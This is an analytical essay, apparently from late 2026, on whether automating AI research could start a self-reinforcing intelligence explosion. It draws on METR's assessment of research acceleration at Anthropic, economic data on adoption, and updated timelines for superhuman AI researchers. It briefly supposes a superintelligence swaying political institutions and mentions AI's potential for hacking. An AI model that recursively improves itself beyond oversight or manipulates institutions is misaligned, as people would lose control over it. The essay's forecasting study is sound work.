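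None of this answers Alexander's point about AI companies, which is correct. A company that uses its own models for research avoids most of what delayed the electrification of factories. Slow diffusion is therefore no reason to doubt that a feedback loop could start. Reasons to doubt it have to come from inside the research process, for example from limited compute or ideas that become harder to find.

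Alexander then makes a more doubtful claim, that once AI companies have superintelligence, they can use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This assumes a system that became superhuman by doing AI research would also be superhuman at politics.

### Whether automated AI research would produce general ability

Reed rejects that assumption. He argues that even fully automating AI research would not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman in every field, because AI gets good at what it can practise, and AI companies lack the data for it to practise most things.

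Reed says programming is an exception because programs are text and the internet holds an enormous number of them. For most other work, the internet mainly holds descriptions of the work and advice about it. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Researchers might find ways for AI to learn much more from each example, but this would not help where there are no examples.

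Reed also does not think that an isolated laboratory could fill the gap with simulations, because it could not reliably tell whether better results in a simulation meant better results in reality. He points to SWE-bench, a test in which AI fixes problems in real software projects. The projects' human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accept. Some information also does not exist until people act. For example, nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for until they have the choice, a point that Reed traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek.

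Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI that improves itself against its own tests to appear to approach superintelligence while gaining little ability outside the laboratory. To do better, companies would have to deploy AI throughout the economy and persuade customers to share data, or recreate parts of the economy themselves.

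If Reed is right, diffusion limits how capable AI becomes as well as how much effect it has. He says that people who stress diffusion had not clearly explained why this is so. That is a little unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose account of self-driving cars contains much of the explanation. Hanson's view that useful tools come from many small insights shared among builders and users also suggests that diffusion limits capability.

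Reed admits that his claim about missing data is "partly a guess". People often become good at new jobs by learning as they go, and an AI that could do the same would not need records of every profession in advance. Reed replies that researchers could not develop such an AI without a wide variety of real problems to test it on. But AI companies already have access to many real problems, since ChatGPT, as Alexander notes, has a few hundred million conversations a day. A company could use these conversations to train and test its models while its automated research continued, so the pace would depend on its most active users, and slower institutions would matter less.

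The argument also has little force for skills that AI can practise and test entirely on computers, such as mathematics, programming and much of hacking. In a May 2026 post on their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. They argue that such harm can be limited by strengthening society's defences. Even on their view, then, a rapid improvement in AI could cause sudden damage decades before it brought economic benefits.

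### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay relied on a survey from August 2024, according to which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their later analysis in June 2026, found that adoption was growing rapidly among both consumers and firms, but that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs and overall productivity appeared small. American productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but they attributed this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They still thought AI would probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and expected most of the transition to lie ahead.

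In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the effect of the data centre boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year by November 2026, but it had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Adding the accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6%. The estimates leave out any gains by businesses that use AI, and Furman called the signs of those gains "debatable and not large".

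Furman had described the pattern among firms in July, in Feng Difan's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Most firms had not yet used AI on a large scale. Some had become temporarily less productive because they were paying staff to work out how to use it. Perhaps 10% had learned how and had made large gains. He expected the other firms to follow, and thought this would raise productivity growth from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, far below the 10% some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour doubles in 28 years at 2.5% growth and in about seven at 10%. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more sceptical. He told Feng that AI did not explain the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025, and that growth had slowed in 2026.

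These figures fit the view of AI as a normal technology. AI went from writing code to solving famous mathematical problems while its effect on productivity remained hard to detect, so better AI does not immediately change the economy. But the figures are much weaker evidence against AI 2027, because in that scenario the decisive progress happens inside an AI company, and productivity elsewhere could stay ordinary until the takeoff was well under way.

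The figures also come from a period when people had to fit AI into their own work. Alexander expects that to become easier as AI becomes more like a human colleague, whom a firm can employ without redesigning its factory. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists obstacles that would remain even if models improved quickly, including court cases, regulation, old computer systems and political opposition. A more capable AI might help a firm replace its old computer systems in weeks, but it could not speed up a court or a legislature unless people chose to let it.

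## What measurements of AI-assisted AI research showed in 2026

A feedback loop could start inside an AI company even if adoption elsewhere is slow, but until 2026 outsiders knew little about AI research inside these companies beyond what the companies announced. In August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave internal access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

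### How fast Anthropic's models improved

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Most of the tests set a clear goal and have answers that a grader can check. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind"). METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

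The ratio also depends on how METR analysed the scores. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, for example about how hard the test questions are, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. An acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is much less certain than "twice as fast" suggests.

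Part of the rise may also have been a single jump. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable model family than its earlier Opus models, and a company can gain once from a new kind of model without doing research any faster afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts that the public models alone could fit that explanation, but argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that it fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well.

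METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

Outsiders cannot check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid revealing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. One reason to take the conclusion seriously is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

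Anthropic's public report in August was more cautious than the confidential version. It said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the confidential version was a speedup just under a factor of two, and the company called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version.

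### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that eight times as much code might multiply researchers' output by about 2.8, the square root of eight. He used a standard economic model of production and assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI speeds up nothing else.

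Even that may be too high, because AI can use more lines of code to do the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the estimate was very imprecise. If Anthropic's code has grown longer by the same factor, and if AI helps less with the most important code, researchers' output has only about doubled. Some of the new code may also be of little use. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that nobody would have written by hand, which draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.

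Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and AI that writes code does not supply more of it. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that research speed is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55. Under that rule, if researchers produce 2.8 times as much, research as a whole moves only about 1.8 times as fast.

### How much research AI could do without people

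Anthropic describes an April 2026 trial in which Claude agents designed all their own experiments on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

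Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when its researchers took a detour in an investigation. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher could have chosen better, so the test shows that the models improved, but not that their judgement is better than a researcher's.

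Both results come from Anthropic, which makes the models and acknowledges that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals. Anthropic quotes one employee who said that people have the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. A company can speed up a great deal this way even if its AI remains poor at deciding what to study.

### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

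If Anthropic's progress has doubled, AI must be helping its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimated by how much. The calculation in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Cotra assumes that compute kept growing at its old rate, so better algorithms had to supply all of the extra progress. If the two had contributed equally before, algorithmic progress would have to triple for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, she uses a factor of two to three.
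2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that progress grows with the square root of labour if compute is unchanged. Labour must then increase by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so the help from AI must keep increasing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary gain at about ten times.

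A tenfold gain in this sense is worth more than giving each researcher nine extra colleagues, because a team of ten has to divide and coordinate its work. Cotra compares the gain to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else.

The result is sensitive to the second step. Using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 instead of one half lowers the range for the necessary labour from 4–9 to about 3.5–7.4. If compute matters more than Cotra assumes, the necessary labour rises.

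Cotra notes that her figure is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. Such reports are weak support for her figure. Kwa recounts that open-source developers in METR's 2025 experiment believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do, but METR (2026) also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's employees for its sample size and framing.

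### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Cotra writes that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but one period of faster progress cannot show that it does. METR's graph compares two straight lines, one steeper than the other, whereas a feedback loop that sustained the acceleration would produce a curve that keeps getting steeper.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three links. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. In this model, each doubling of capability yields *a* doublings of labour, each doubling of labour yields *b* doublings of effort, and each doubling of cumulative effort yields *r* doublings of capability. With compute fixed, progress accelerates if *a* × *b* × *r* is greater than one.

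The worked example of Good's argument set *a* and *b* to one, so the dividing line was *r* = 1. If labour supplies half of research effort, as in Cotra's second step, *b* is one half and *r* must exceed two. If each doubling of capability also yields two doublings of labour, *a* is two and the dividing line returns to one. Eth and Davidson concluded in 2025 that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns, which implies that *r* could be above one. That would not be enough if compute limits research and *a* is low.

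In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could substitute for compute, so compute would not strictly limit an AI-driven acceleration. Their other model accounted for experiments needing more compute as the leading models grow, and there labour and compute were complements, meaning that extra labour is of little use without extra compute. The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether researchers need experiments at the scale of the largest models.

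METR's finding suggests that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute. Davidson takes this to rule out the strongest bottleneck view, that extra labour makes little difference when compute growth stays the same. He still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and researchers would need larger training runs to discover their benefits. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

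Davidson changed his view of the first link most, because a moderate rise in capability seemed to have brought a large rise in useful labour. He also thinks research effort produced somewhat more progress than he expected, partly through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but "far from inevitable".

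Cotra calculated her tenfold figure by assuming how much labour and compute each contribute, so using it as evidence of labour's contribution would be circular.

### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

The technology writer Ramez Naam had argued the opposite six weeks before METR's assessment, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expected very rapid progress in AI, but argued that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that ideas get harder to find, so better AI might be needed just to keep progress from slowing. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data available in September.

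METR's finding weakens the last of these points. Anthropic's unreleased models, which Naam could not have seen, strengthen the case that progress has sped up. If Davidson is right that a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour, the self-improvement loop is also likely to be stronger than it appeared from the data in September.

Naam's central claim still stands, however, because it is about whether the loop can sustain itself. AI could double the pace of research for a year, but the pace could then fall as improvements became harder to find. Cotra's third step describes the same problem, in which AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. METR's finding makes a fivefold to tenfold shortfall less plausible, but it does not show that the shortfall has disappeared. Naam called for better data and acknowledged that he might be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly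 underestimated AI progress.

### The AI 2027 authors' new forecasts

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that quantitative measures of AI progress were advancing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had changed little by August. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, then gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. The group uses that term for AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it.

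In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change. The forecasters calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of their scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

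They checked the forecast with several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each point on the capability index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
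| Run the authors' full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The simple extrapolations of research judgement and of Anthropic's automation figures do not include any further speed-up from automation, so a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 doesn't require a self-sustaining loop, although a rapid advance from there to superintelligence probably would. The full model includes this feedback and gives the earliest date. Requiring its runs to also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May moved that date later.

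These methods draw heavily on evidence about one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's uncertain estimates. If the true acceleration were 1.4 and AI accounted for 80% of it, AI would have sped up progress by only about 1.3 times. The full model had just failed to predict the speed-up, for reasons its authors could not establish.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the new forecasts but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said that, without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.
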